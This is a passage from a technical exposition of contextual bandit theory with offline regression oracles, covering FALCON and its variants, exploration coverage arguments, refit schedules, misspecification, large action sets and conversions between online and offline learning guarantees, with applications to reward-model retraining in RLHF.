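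where $m(T)$ is the number of epochs. This is the best possible rate up to a factor that hardly grows. More frequent refits are allowed and don't affect the rate.

The proof gives a leading constant of 860. With ten actions, a million functions and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound only drops below the trivial bound $T$ after about 174 million rounds, whereas SquareCB's bound was already informative at 100,000. Theorem 1 shows how regret grows, but it doesn't reliably predict the regret of a particular run.

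FALCON+ extends the method to infinite classes and to any regression procedure with a known error bound. Let $n_m = \tau_m - \tau_{m-1}$ be the length of epoch $m$. The oracle now receives only the data of the latest epoch, and the learner sets

$$\gamma_m = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{K}{\varepsilon(n_{m-1})}},$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ is the bound in the fresh-data guarantee. That bound must hold with high probability for $n$ independent examples whatever action distribution produced them. Theorem 2 adds a schedule condition, $\tau_m \ge 2^m$, and assumes that $\gamma_m$ never decreases. Regret is then of order

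$$\sqrt K \sum_{m \ge 2} n_m \sqrt{\varepsilon(n_{m-1})} .$$

Each round in epoch $m$ incurs regret of about $\sqrt{K\varepsilon(n_{m-1})}$, so the quality of the last fit determines the regret of every decision until the next one. Simchi-Levi and Xu discard older data to avoid a more complicated argument about dependent examples.

The paper gives two schedules, in which epoch $m$ ends after round $\tau_m$. With $\tau_m = 2^m$, a run of a million rounds has 20 epochs, and the learner need not know $T$. A learner that knows $T$ can instead use $\tau_m = \lfloor 2T^{1-2^{-m}} \rfloor$. For a million rounds, the epochs then end after rounds 2,000, 63,245, 355,655 and 843,393, and a fifth epoch runs to the end. Four refits are enough because each epoch's length stays in proportion to the accuracy of the fit it uses, so every epoch adds regret of order $\sqrt T$. The total rises by a factor of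 $\log\log T$, which is less than 4 for any realistic $T$.

### How earlier exploration covers later decisions

SquareCB's analysis treats each round separately and relies on the online oracle for everything else. With an offline oracle, the proof must show that data from one epoch are informative about decisions in the next, even though the action probabilities have changed.

Simchi-Levi and Xu do this by looking at fixed rules $\pi$ that assign one action to each context. Let $R(\pi)$ be the true mean reward of such a rule, averaged over contexts, and let $\hat R_m(\pi)$ be the value that $\hat f_m$ predicts for it. Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi)$ for the true and predicted shortfall from the best rule. As in SquareCB's proof, $1/p_m(a \mid x)$ is at most $K$ plus $\gamma_m$ times the predicted gap of $a$. Averaging over contexts gives

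$$\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_m(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right] \le K + \gamma_m\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi).$$

The left side measures how rarely the learner takes the actions that the rule $\pi$ would take. It is small for every rule that looks good, even if the learner never adopts that rule.

For FALCON+, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the error in the predicted value of $\pi$ in the following epoch:

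$$\big|\hat R_{m+1}(\pi) - R(\pi)\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_m(\pi(x)\mid x)}\right]\varepsilon(n_m)} .$$

An induction over epochs combines these facts. Suppose that in epoch $m$ the predicted shortfall of the truly best rule is at most $5.15K/\gamma_m$. The average inverse probability of its actions is then at most $6.15K$, so the epoch's data contain enough examples of those actions. The next fit therefore predicts the value of the best rule to within about $1.24K/\gamma_{m+1}$, and its predicted shortfall stays small. A rule that looks bad gets fewer examples and a less accurate estimate. That does no harm, because the possible error grows only with the square root of its predicted shortfall, so the learner cannot mistake a very bad rule for a good one. The result, for every $\pi$ and every epoch, is

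$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \le 2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_m(\pi) + \frac{5.15K}{\gamma_m}.$$

The learner's own predicted shortfall is at most $K/\gamma_m$, so its expected regret per round is at most $7.15K/\gamma_m$. For FALCON+, this bound equals $14.3\sqrt{K\varepsilon(n_{m-1})}$. With ten actions, the bound falls below 1 once the mean squared error is below about 0.0005, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 in the predicted reward.

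The argument requires contexts to come from one fixed distribution, so that the average over contexts is the same in the old epoch and the new one. If next month's prompts differ from last month's, a reward model's accuracy on last month's prompts is only weak evidence that it will be accurate on the new ones.

### A weekly schedule

Engineers usually refit on a calendar. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week for 52 weeks, with $K = 10$ and a million functions, and suppose that a fit on $n$ examples has error $\log|\mathcal F|/n$, which is $13.8/n$. Dropping all constants, a week that relies on a fit to $n$ examples costs

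$$10{,}000 \times \sqrt{10 \times 13.8/n} .$$

If the engineers refit on all the data, the regret in week $m$ falls to $1{,}175/\sqrt{m-1}$, and weeks 2 to 52 add up to about 15,000. If they refit on only the latest week, the regret is 1,175 in each of those weeks, and the total is about 60,000. Week 2 is the same in both cases because only one week of data exists. The first week, before any fit exists, adds at most 10,000 in both cases.

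The linear growth is easy to derive. With equal batches of $b$ rounds and a fit to the latest batch only, each batch costs $b\sqrt{K\varepsilon(b)}$. There are $T/b$ batches, so the total is

$$\frac{T}{b} \times b\sqrt{K\varepsilon(b)} = T\sqrt{K\varepsilon(b)} .$$

No term under the square root depends on $T$. The learner forgets as much as it learns, so its accuracy stays at the level it can reach with one week of data.

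Equal batches also fall outside Theorem 2, which requires $\tau_m \ge 2^m$. With 10,000 rounds a week, this condition fails from week 18. The proof still works if the learner holds $\gamma$ fixed from the second week and divides $\delta$ equally among the weeks, but it then gives exactly this linear bound. Equal weeks do satisfy FALCON's condition $\tau_m \le 2\tau_{m-1}$. Only the long first epoch violates the conditions of Theorem 1, and in the proof this only adds the epoch's length to the regret.

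| Refit | Data used | Refits in 1 year | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every week | all | 51 | 15,000 | 52,000 |
| every week | latest week | 51 | 60,000 | 610,000 |
| after weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, … | latest epoch | 6 | 24,000 | 87,000 |

Discarding data therefore does little harm when epochs double, since the latest epoch always holds about half of everything collected, but it does much more when epochs stay the same length. With the constants from the proofs, the bounds for both weekly schedules exceed the 520,000 rounds in the year, so the table can be used to rank schedules but not to predict losses.

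Asghari and colleagues' periodic RLHF uses equal batches and refits on all the data, so it follows the schedule in the top row. Wolf and colleagues' loop can instead refit on only the last dataset, and that option follows the schedule in the middle row.

### What changes when the oracle is SGD

Theorem 2 suits a network trained by SGD in several ways. It allows inexact optimization and does not require $\hat f_m$ to belong to $\mathcal F$. Labels may arrive late and in any order, as long as they arrive before the epoch's data go to the oracle, so a rating team can work through a week's comparisons at its own pace. For a bound on expected regret alone, rewards need not lie between 0 and 1. It is enough that the largest gap between two actions' mean rewards is at most $\sqrt K$ on average over contexts.

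The other conditions are harder to meet. Inverse gap weighting is essential because the proof depends on the link between an action's probability and its predicted gap. A policy that samples in proportion to $e^{\eta \hat f}$, as a softmax does, breaks that link. With ten actions and $\gamma = \eta = 100$, inverse gap weighting tries an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best once in 20 rounds. The softmax tries it less than once in 20,000, so the next batch will contain little evidence of whether the network underrated it. Standard RLHF algorithms train a policy to score highly and don't control these probabilities.

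The learner must also know the error bound in advance, and held-out loss alone cannot establish it because of rater noise. The bound must hold for any action distribution because the data come from whatever policy the loop has reached, including one that writes nearly the same kind of answer every time.

Suppose engineers warm-start each fit from the previous network's weights and train on only the latest epoch. Those weights were already fixed when the epoch began, so the new examples are still independent given the past, and the data condition still holds. But $\varepsilon(n)$ now has to describe SGD started from those weights and hold for every set of weights the loop could pass on.

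If training always came close to the minimum of the loss, and every near-minimizer generalized well, the starting point would not matter and the old bound would apply. For a deep network trained for a limited number of steps, the starting point can help or hurt. The old weights may carry information from years of comparisons, which would make the true error much smaller than $n$ examples alone could achieve. They may also leave the network worse than a fresh start would, as some experiments have found. A bound that depends only on the size of the latest batch does not account for information in the old weights. The guarantee for equal weeks therefore stays linear even if the warm-started network keeps improving, unless someone proves a better $\varepsilon$ for that procedure.

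Theorem 2 does not apply when a warm-started network is trained on old and new data pooled together. Theorem 1 assumes an exact least-squares fit over a finite class. In the argument for Theorem 1, the starting weights matter only through how close the final training loss gets to the minimum.

Simchi-Levi and Xu do give one example with deep networks. They take a rate that Farrell, Liang and Misra published in 2021 for standard fully connected networks with ReLU units. The setting has $d$ continuous input features, a separate network for each action, and true reward functions that have $\beta$ derivatives in a suitable sense. An error of order $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$, up to logarithms, gives

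$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) \lesssim T^{\frac{\beta+2d}{2\beta+2d}} .$$

The paper prints $\beta + 2d$ in the denominator of the error exponent, but that does not match the regret it derives. When $\beta = d$, the regret grows like $T^{3/4}$. With $\beta = 2$ and $d = 10$, it grows like $T^{11/12}$, and halving the average loss per round takes 4,096 times as many rounds. A prompt and its answer have far more than ten features. The rate also applies to the best-fitting network of a suitable size, which SGD may not find. If engineers freeze every layer but the last, the model is a linear function of $d$ fixed features, and FALCON+ with least squares has regret of order $\sqrt{KT(d + \log T)}$.

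### Objections from practice

*RIE-Greedy*, whose authors include two people at the marketing company Braze, lists reasons why practitioners find FALCON hard to use. They have no way to obtain the error bound for a boosted tree or a neural network, and a bad guess can make the algorithm purely greedy or make it sample uniformly. FALCON+ discards data that would still be useful if nothing had changed. If preferences drift, the ever longer epochs make updates rarer when a team needs them more often. Many systems instead refit on a sliding window of recent data.

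The proof tolerates a fair amount of misestimation in the error bound, though the complaint about that bound is right in principle. Suppose the true error is $s$ times the assumed one in every epoch. Repeating the induction with this factor replaces the constant 7.15 by about $4 + 3.1s$. Guessing ten times too low raises the regret bound by 56% relative to that of a learner that knows the true error, and guessing ten times too high raises it by 91%. Guessing a thousand times too low raises it about 14-fold, and a thousand times too high about 18-fold. The complaint still applies to large networks, where nobody can rule out a guess that far off.

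The paper also reports simulations based on about 200,000 decisions from an email campaign, with 113 features describing the customer and 50 possible offers. A boosted tree trained on these decisions served as the true reward function. Each simulated learner started with 1,000 random decisions and then refitted its own boosted trees after every 100 decisions. The simulations tested inverse gap weighting with $\gamma = c\sqrt{Kn}$, not FALCON+ itself. Here $n$ is the amount of data in the buffer, and $c$ was chosen by grid search.

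In a reduced problem with two customer features and 18 offers, a purely greedy learner with overfitted trees did badly. Adding the FALCON-style rule or stopping training early each helped a great deal. With a well-tuned $c$, the FALCON-style rule did better than greedy choice with early stopping. In the full problem without drift, all the methods performed about equally, including the purely greedy one. The paper's explanation is that customers vary so much that a greedy learner tries most offers anyway. When the reward function changed midway and all learners kept only their latest 4,500 observations, those that used early stopping adapted faster, and adding explicit exploration to early stopping helped little or made results worse.

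Their theory for this covers the case of two actions and no contexts. A boosted tree keeps its first split only if the same action looks better in both of two random halves of the data. When the evidence is weak, the halves often differ, so the tree predicts the same reward for both actions and the learner chooses at random. The resulting choice probabilities are close to those of Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one.

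These results suggest that a team with varied prompts may not need much deliberate exploration, but FALCON's guarantee doesn't cover a greedy learner. Between refits, a greedy learner takes one action per context with probability 1, so the average inverse probability in the proof is infinite for any rule that chooses differently. The simulations also lasted at most 16,000 decisions and used trees. A language model can generate far more kinds of answer than a campaign has offers, so varied prompts may not be enough for the team to try every good kind.

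### When the class is wrong

When the model class comes within $\epsilon$ of the truth, FALCON+ has extra regret of order $\epsilon\sqrt K\,T$, provided that the learner knows $\epsilon$ and adds $\epsilon^2$ to its error bound. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) shows what can happen when the learner ignores misspecification.

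Their example has a context $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 earns 1 on average if $x > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always earns 0.5. The learner runs FALCON+ with a linear model. A line cannot represent the jump in action 1's reward, but some lines still pick the right action in every context. When the learner finds such a line, it takes action 1 almost only where $x > 0.5$, so the next batch has few examples of action 1 elsewhere. The line fitted to that skewed batch leads to many mistakes. Those mistakes produce balanced data, and the cycle repeats. Over 50 simulations, average regret first fell and then rose as the epochs got longer.

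This failure is relevant to retraining a reward network on only the latest batch. A good policy produces one-sided data, which are bad for training its successor, and the data become more one-sided as the policy improves.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fix this with an algorithm called Safe-FALCON, which runs FALCON+ with a slightly smaller $\gamma_m$ and regularly checks whether the total reward has dropped below what the theory predicts for a correct class. If it has, the learner permanently returns to the action probabilities of the earlier epoch with the best guaranteed reward. The extra regret is of order $\sqrt{KB}\,T$, where $B$ is the mean squared error of the best function in the class, under the least favourable action distribution that the class can induce. The learner does not need to know $B$. This result is better than one in terms of $\epsilon$, because an average error can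 be much smaller than the largest error over all inputs.

They also construct problems on which every algorithm of this type loses at least a constant times $\sqrt{KB}$ per round, provided its action probabilities depend on the context only through functions in the class. Safe-FALCON's drawback is that it stops learning at the switch. In their simulation, the switch happened some time after epoch 12, and regret per round stayed constant from then on. A team training a reward network could do something similar by keeping old checkpoints and rolling back when measured quality falls, though it would probably want to resume training afterwards.

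### Large action sets and changing contexts

A factor of $\sqrt K$ rules out treating every possible response as an action. Qin and Zhang address this with OE2D, short for "offline estimation to decisions". It keeps FALCON+'s epochs and its refits on the latest epoch, and replaces inverse gap weighting with an optimization problem that the learner solves for each context. The learner competes with a chosen set $\Lambda$ of action distributions. To measure how well data from a distribution $p$ would reveal the value of some $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$, Qin and Zhang define

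$$C(p, \lambda) = \sup_{g, g'} \frac{\big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[g(a) - g'(a)]\big)^2}{\alpha + \mathbb E_{a \sim p}\big[(g(a) - g'(a))^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $g'$ range over the reward functions possible in this context and $\alpha$ is a small constant. A large value means that two reward functions could agree on nearly all the data from $p$ and still disagree about $\lambda$. With $\hat g$ as the current estimate, the learner picks the $p$ that attains the minimum in

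$$\min_{p}\, \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \Big( \mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[\hat g(a)] - \mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat g(a)] + \tfrac1\gamma\, C(p,\lambda) \Big).$$

The decision-offline estimation coefficient (DOEC) is the value of this minimum for the least favourable $\hat g$. It is small if some distribution both looks nearly optimal and collects data about every competitor, with better coverage for the competitors that look good. Solving the minimisation exactly can be as hard as 3-SAT, an intractable logic problem, so Qin and Zhang replace $C$ with simpler upper bounds.

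With these bounds, the coefficient is at most $D/\gamma$ in three settings. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{D\,T\log|\mathcal F|}$ up to logarithmic factors, with about $\log T$ refits. In one setting there are $K$ separate actions, so $D = K$, and the solution is a version of inverse gap weighting. In another, the reward in each context is linear in $d$ known features of the action, and $D = d$ regardless of the number of actions.

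The remaining setting suits language models best. The learner competes only with distributions that make no action more than $1/h$ times as likely as a fixed base distribution does, and $D = 1/h$. If the base distribution is a pretrained language model and $h = 0.01$, the learner competes with roughly a random draw from the best 1% of that model's answers. The regret bound is then the same as for 100 actions, even if there are $10^{70}$ possible responses.

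DOEC resembles an older quantity for online oracles, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced in 2021. For competitors that are single actions, it is

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{g^*}\; \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\Big[\max_{a'} g^*(a') - g^*(a) - \gamma\,(\hat g(a) - g^*(a))^2\Big].$$

SquareCB's per-round inequality is a bound of this kind, bounding regret in terms of squared error. DEC contains the current estimate's error under the current $p$, and only an online oracle controls that error. DOEC replaces the error with coverage, so it can be used when the estimate came from an earlier batch.

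Qin and Zhang prove that any $p$ with a DOEC value of at most $V$ has a DEC value of at most $V + 1/\gamma + \gamma\alpha$. To see why, split the regret against a competitor $\lambda$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_\lambda[\hat g] - \mathbb E_p[\hat g]}_{\text{predicted regret}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_\lambda[g^* - \hat g]}_{\text{underrating } \lambda} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_p[\hat g - g^*]}_{\text{overrating } p} .$$

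By the definition of $C$, the square of the underrating term is at most $C(p,\lambda)$ times the sum of $\alpha$ and the squared error under $p$. The term is therefore at most $C(p,\lambda)/\gamma$ plus a multiple of $\gamma$ times that sum. The overrating term is at most $1/\gamma$ plus a multiple of $\gamma$ times the squared error. Adding the parts gives the result.

An exploration rule designed for an offline oracle thus also works with an online one, which explains why inverse gap weighting appears in both SquareCB and FALCON. The theorem does not cover the reverse direction, and Qin and Zhang leave open whether a large DOEC means a problem is truly hard.

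Qin and Zhang bound regret separately for each context before averaging, which lets them relax the assumption that contexts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The distribution can change from round to round as long as its density stays within a factor $A$ of some base distribution's density. The regret bound then grows by a factor of $A^{3/2}$, which is 2.8 for $A = 2$ and 32 for $A = 10$. They believe this is the first guarantee for an offline oracle beyond identically distributed contexts. The guarantee could cover an assistant whose mix of prompts shifts a little over the year, but the bound soon becomes useless if users bring kinds of task that were once very rare.

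## Converting one guarantee into the other

SquareCB needs a next-input guarantee, and FALCON+ needs a fresh-data guarantee. An engineer may have a learner that satisfies one of them and want to run the algorithm that needs the other. Converting an online guarantee into an offline one takes only a short derivation. The reverse conversion is possible for finite classes, but it requires a record of past inputs and, in general, an infeasible amount of computation. Using the latest fit as it is avoids this computation, but in the worst case that fit is wrong on every new input.

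### From online to offline

Online-to-batch conversion runs an online learner once through a batch of $n$ independent examples and averages the predictors that it produces along the way. As before, $\hat f_t$ is the learner's function after the first $t-1$ examples. The averaged predictor is

$$\bar f(z) = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat f_t(z).$$

Its error bound follows in three steps.

1. The learner fixed $\hat f_t$ before it saw example $t$, and the examples are independent, so $z_t$ is a fresh test input for $\hat f_t$. By the identity that links excess loss to squared distance, the expected excess loss of $\hat f_t$ over $f^*$ in round $t$ is therefore its fresh-data error.
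2. If $f^*$ is in the class, these excess losses add up to at most the prediction regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(n)$. The average fresh-data error of the $n$ predictors is then at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(n)/n$ in expectation.
3. Squared error is a convex function of the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the error of the average prediction is at most the average of the errors.

Together these give

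$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar f(z) - f^*(z))^2\big] \le \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(n)}{n}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001), proved a version that holds with high probability for any bounded convex loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the averaged predictor's expected loss on a new example exceeds the learner's average loss along the stream by at most $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. For 25,600 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.015. The average loss along the stream is the next-step loss, so a team making one pass through independent data can compute the bound from its training log without a held-out set.

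That margin is too coarse for FALCON+, because a squared error of order $1/\sqrt n$ leads to regret of order $T^{3/4}$. The concentration argument from SquareCB's analysis gives a smaller one. Applied to the whole input instead of only the action, it shows that with probability $1-\delta$ the squared error of $\bar f$ is at most

$$\varepsilon(n) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(n) + 16\log(2/\delta)}{n}.$$

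FALCON+ can use this $\varepsilon(n)$ directly because it requires an error bound that holds whatever action distribution produced the batch, and an online learner's guarantee holds on every sequence. At the end of each epoch, the learner makes one pass through that epoch's data and averages its predictors. If epochs double in length, decision regret is of order $\sqrt{KT(\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(T) + \log(1/\delta))}$, up to a logarithmic factor in the number of epochs. This is essentially SquareCB's rate.

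The team gains the convenience of FALCON+ but gives up SquareCB's ability to handle arbitrary contexts. The constants also get worse. For exponential weights on a million functions with $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon(n)$ is about $114/n$. With ten actions, the FALCON+ bound on regret per round falls below 1 only once the previous epoch has about 234,000 examples.

### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

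The third step of the proof averages the predictors' outputs. Squared loss is convex in the output regardless of how the output depends on the weights, so this step is also valid for deep networks. The second step relies on a bound on prediction regret, and nobody has established a useful one for ordinary deep networks.

Averaging outputs also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a network makes one pass through 25,600 comparisons and updates after every 64. The pass produces 400 versions of the network, and the averaged predictor has to run all of them to score one answer.

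Averaging the weights would produce a single network. For a linear model, this gives the same predictions as averaging the models' predictions. It also works for the Bradley-Terry model on frozen features if we measure error by the log loss, which is convex in the last layer's weights. With even one trainable hidden layer, convexity can fail. For example, a network that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$ predicts $uvx$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both predict $x$, so averaging their predictions also gives $x$, but averaging the weights gives $(0, 0)$, which predicts 0 for every input.

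Versions a few SGD steps apart are much closer together than these two, so averaging their weights may do no harm. Experiments with moving averages of weights can test this for a given network, but Jensen's inequality doesn't guarantee it.

Recent work on these conversions does not fill the gap. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) notes that online gradient descent with the standard conversion already reaches the best possible rate, $T^{-1/2}$, for convex Lipschitz objectives, and seeks faster rates when the objective is also smooth. Both cases assume convexity. *Improving Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion for Smooth Optimization via Double Optimism* (2025) does not, but it has a different goal. An online learner chooses each update to the weights, and the result is a nearly stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is close to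 zero. Weights at a stationary point may predict badly. In the tiny network, the useless weights $(0, 0)$ are a stationary point for any data, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight.

### Choosing one version

A team that wants a single network can pick one of the versions instead of averaging them. If it picks uniformly at random, the expected fresh-data error equals the average error of all the versions, so the bound $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathsf{Sq}}(n)/n$ holds without the Jensen step. However, the team may pick a poor early version.

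Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a more careful rule for losses that are not convex, which needs no separate validation set. It computes each version's average loss on the examples that came after it, adds a penalty that grows as fewer such examples remain, and picks the version with the lowest total. With high probability, the chosen version's expected loss exceeds the average next-step loss by at most order $\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)/n}$. But if we use only this theorem, the regret bound for FALCON+ is roughly $T^{3/4}$ even when prediction regret is logarithmic. For online gradient descent, the rule barely worsens the bound, since prediction regret of order $\sqrt n$ already leads to $T^{3/4}$.

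Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, give a rule that improves on the uniform choice and never does worse in expectation. It scores each version from the first half of the run between 0 and 1, as one minus the version's loss on a single example from the second half. It then keeps each of these versions with probability equal to its score and picks uniformly among those kept, or among all the first-half versions if none are kept. Versions from the second half keep their uniform probabilities. With two scored versions whose expected scores are 0.9 and 0.5, a uniform pick has an expected score of 0.70, and a pick by this rule has 0.78. The gain grows with the variance in quality, so the rule helps most when the network improves a lot early in the run.

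The method uses the second-half examples both to train later versions and to score earlier ones. Bhaskara and colleagues show that the simpler approach of reusing the next-step losses the run has already produced fails in a general sequential setting, where each score can influence the quality of later versions. In that setting, any rule other than the uniform choice is worse than uniform in some case.

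None of these guarantees covers the final version, which is the natural one to deploy. A learner could predict perfectly for the whole pass and then, after the last example, switch to a function that is wrong everywhere. Its cumulative error would still be zero, because it never makes a prediction with the new function during the pass. SGD with a small step size would not normally do this, but the bound on cumulative error doesn't rule it out.

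### From offline to online

Foster and colleagues, who use the in-sample guarantee described earlier, study the opposite conversion. A learner with access to the labels could run exponential weights without using the offline oracle, so they hide the labels from the learner to find out how useful the offline fits are by themselves. Each round of their protocol, called oracle-efficient online estimation, has three steps.

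1. The offline oracle fits the data from all earlier rounds and gives the learner a function $\hat f_t$ with total in-sample error of at most $\beta$.
2. The learner uses the fits it has received and the list of past inputs to form its own predictor, which may be random.
3. Nature chooses the next input, and the predictor's error at that input counts.

Nature may choose the input after seeing the learner's rule but not the learner's random draws. The learner later sees the input but never the label.

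Their algorithm for this protocol, Version Space Averaging, keeps every function that is compatible with all the fits so far:

$$\mathcal F_t = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal F : \sum_{\tau < s} \big(\hat f_s(z_\tau) - f(z_\tau)\big)^2 \le \beta \ \text{ for every } s \le t \Big\}.$$

It then predicts with a random member of $\mathcal F_t$ or, for a convex loss such as squared error, with the average of all members. The true function always stays in $\mathcal F_t$ because every fit is within $\beta$ of it on past inputs.

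The error bound comes from charging each function for its mistakes when it leaves the set. For squared error between 0 and 1, any function still in the set has a total in-sample error of at most $4\beta$ against the truth, since both it and the truth are close to the latest fit. By the end of its last round in the set, it has therefore accumulated at most $4\beta + 1$. Its share of the average was never more than $1/|\mathcal F_t|$, where $t$ is that last round, because the set only shrinks. Adding up all the functions gives

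$$(4\beta + 1) \sum_{t} \frac{|\mathcal F_t| - |\mathcal F_{t+1}|}{|\mathcal F_t|} \;\le\; (4\beta+1) \log |\mathcal F| .$$

The total next-input error is thus of order $(\beta + 1)\log|\mathcal F|$. For least squares, $\beta$ is of order $\log|\mathcal F|$, so the total is of order $\log^2|\mathcal F|$, compared with $\log|\mathcal F|$ for exponential weights. In a contextual bandit, the larger error raises the regret bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal F|}$, ignoring terms logarithmic in $T$, which is 3.7 for a million functions.

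No method that uses only the fits and inputs can do much better in general. The proof uses $N$ inputs and all $2^N$ ways to label them with 0 or 1. The oracle returns 0 for an input until that input has appeared about $\beta$ times, which its error allowance permits. The sequence repeats each input about $\beta$ times before moving to the next, so the learner gets no information about an input's label while that input is still appearing, and it guesses wrong half the time. With $N = 100$ and $\beta = 10$, the expected number of errors is 500. A learner that saw the labels would make about 50, since it would guess only the first time each input appeared.

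### The cost of computing the conversion

Version Space Averaging has to check every function in the class, so it is as impractical for a neural network as exponential weights. Foster and colleagues show that the difficulty is not specific to their algorithm. Their result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography. Under it, some classes have perfect, efficiently computable offline fits, yet every polynomial-time conversion makes at least $T/4$ errors in expectation over $T$ rounds, for any polynomial $T$. Random guessing would make $T/2$. With unlimited computing time, a conversion can keep the number of errors below a constant times the square root of the input length, however many rounds there are. The proof uses fits from outside the class, and Foster and colleagues left open in 2024 whether fits from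 inside the class would make an efficient conversion possible.

Conditional density estimation, where the learner predicts a probability distribution over outcomes, is an exception. It covers preference data, since a reward network predicts such a distribution for each comparison. For this problem, an efficient conversion exists whenever there is an efficient online learner that sees all the data and satisfies a suitable high-probability bound.

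The method estimates the preference probability at each input in hindsight, by averaging many fits made after the input appeared. These fits all include the input in their training data, so their average is usually close to the true probability. The converter draws a simulated label from this average and passes it, after a delay, to the ordinary online learner. With a good base learner, total error grows roughly like $\sqrt T$.

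The conversion lets an online base learner work without real labels, but that learner must already have a proven next-input guarantee for the same class. A team with a reward network would still need such a learner, and no efficient one with a useful guarantee is known for ordinary deep networks.

### Using only the latest fit

The simplest conversion is to predict with $\hat f_t$ itself. Foster and colleagues call a method memoryless if it uses only the newest offline fit, possibly transformed. They prove that for some class of $N$ functions on $N$ inputs, every memoryless method can have an error of order $N(\beta+1)$, or $T$ if that is smaller. Version Space Averaging would have an error of order $(\beta+1)\log N$ on the same class.

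For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 functions, where function $i$ gives 1 on input $i$ and 0 on all others. Suppose also that each fit is right on every input seen so far and wrong on every other input. The in-sample error is then zero in every round, so $\beta = 0$. If each round has a new input, the latest fit is wrong in all 1,000 rounds.

The classical halving algorithm does far better. It predicts by a majority vote of the functions that agree with all past labels. If it has the list of past inputs, it can recover those labels by evaluating a perfectly fitting function on those inputs. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, so starting from 1,000, it can make at most nine mistakes before only the true function is left.

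| Predictor | Information used | Errors on 1,000 new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest fit, any function allowed | newest fit | 1,000 |
| Latest fit, always a function from the class | newest fit | up to 999 |
| Halving | fits and past inputs | at most 9 |
| Version Space Averaging | fits and past inputs | at most 6.9 on average |

A cleverer transformation of the latest fit doesn't solve the problem. In the proof for $\beta = 0$, the oracle's fit gives 1 on every input not yet seen and on the one input where the truth is 1. A memoryless learner can't distinguish the correct 1 from the others. If it predicts 1 wherever the fit does, nature presents new inputs, and nearly all its predictions on them are wrong. If it predicts 0 instead, nature presents the special input repeatedly. The lower bound still holds if the learner stores all its old fits but not the inputs. If it also stored the inputs,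 it could identify which of the fits' predictions are based on data.

The second row of the table is closest to a reward network. A network trained by SGD computes a function from its class, so it cannot produce the arbitrary fits in the first row if the class excludes them. Foster and colleagues prove the same lower bound for fits from inside the class, provided that the learner also predicts with functions from the class and applies the same rule in every round. Deploying the latest checkpoint satisfies both conditions. The example then works like the refitting counterexample for SquareCB. The oracle returns function $j$ for some unseen input $j$, and nature presents that input next. This repeats until only the true function is left.

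Policy training can supply the inputs that nature would choose here, without any adversary. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are possible answers to one prompt. Function $j$ gives answer $j$ a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, so a policy trained on that reward writes answer $j$. The rater rejects it, the team retrains the reward network, and the new network prefers another untested answer. Any learner would need many attempts to find a single good answer among 1,000, so the network causes only part of the lost reward. But the average of the remaining functions would have rated each untested answer at about 0.001, instead of one of them at 1.

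The theorem concerns the worst oracle that the in-sample guarantee permits. Reward networks usually generalize to new answers to some extent, and one that generalizes well is a better oracle than the theorem assumes. A network that generalizes and one that has memorized its data both have zero in-sample error, so that error can't be used to tell them apart. The in-sample guarantee is enough if only a few distinct inputs ever occur, because the latest fit then has a total error of order $(\beta+1)\log T$ times the number of distinct inputs. Prompts paired with freshly written answers rarely repeat, so this bound is of little use in RLHF.

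### Why FALCON can rely on the latest fit

FALCON also acts only on the newest fit, yet it has optimal regret. The impossibility theorem does not apply because FALCON's contexts come independently from one distribution, and its analysis bounds a fit's error over that whole distribution, not just on the contexts in the data. Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the example are equally likely contexts. Function $j$ differs from the truth on only two of them, so its mean squared error on fresh contexts is 0.002. An adversary can present context $j$ immediately after the fit, but independent draws produce it once in 1,000 rounds on average.

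The learner's actions are still adaptive, which leaves a limited form of the original problem. For contexts from a fixed distribution, Foster and colleagues prove that the latest fits do satisfy a next-input guarantee without any conversion. Suppose the error of each fit, averaged over contexts and summed over all earlier policies, is at most $\beta$. The total next-input error is then of order

$$\sqrt{K T \beta \log T} + K .$$

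The bound holds because no policy can give a context-action pair more than $K$ times the probability it has when actions are chosen uniformly at random. A learner therefore cannot keep moving to inputs that are entirely new relative to its earlier data.

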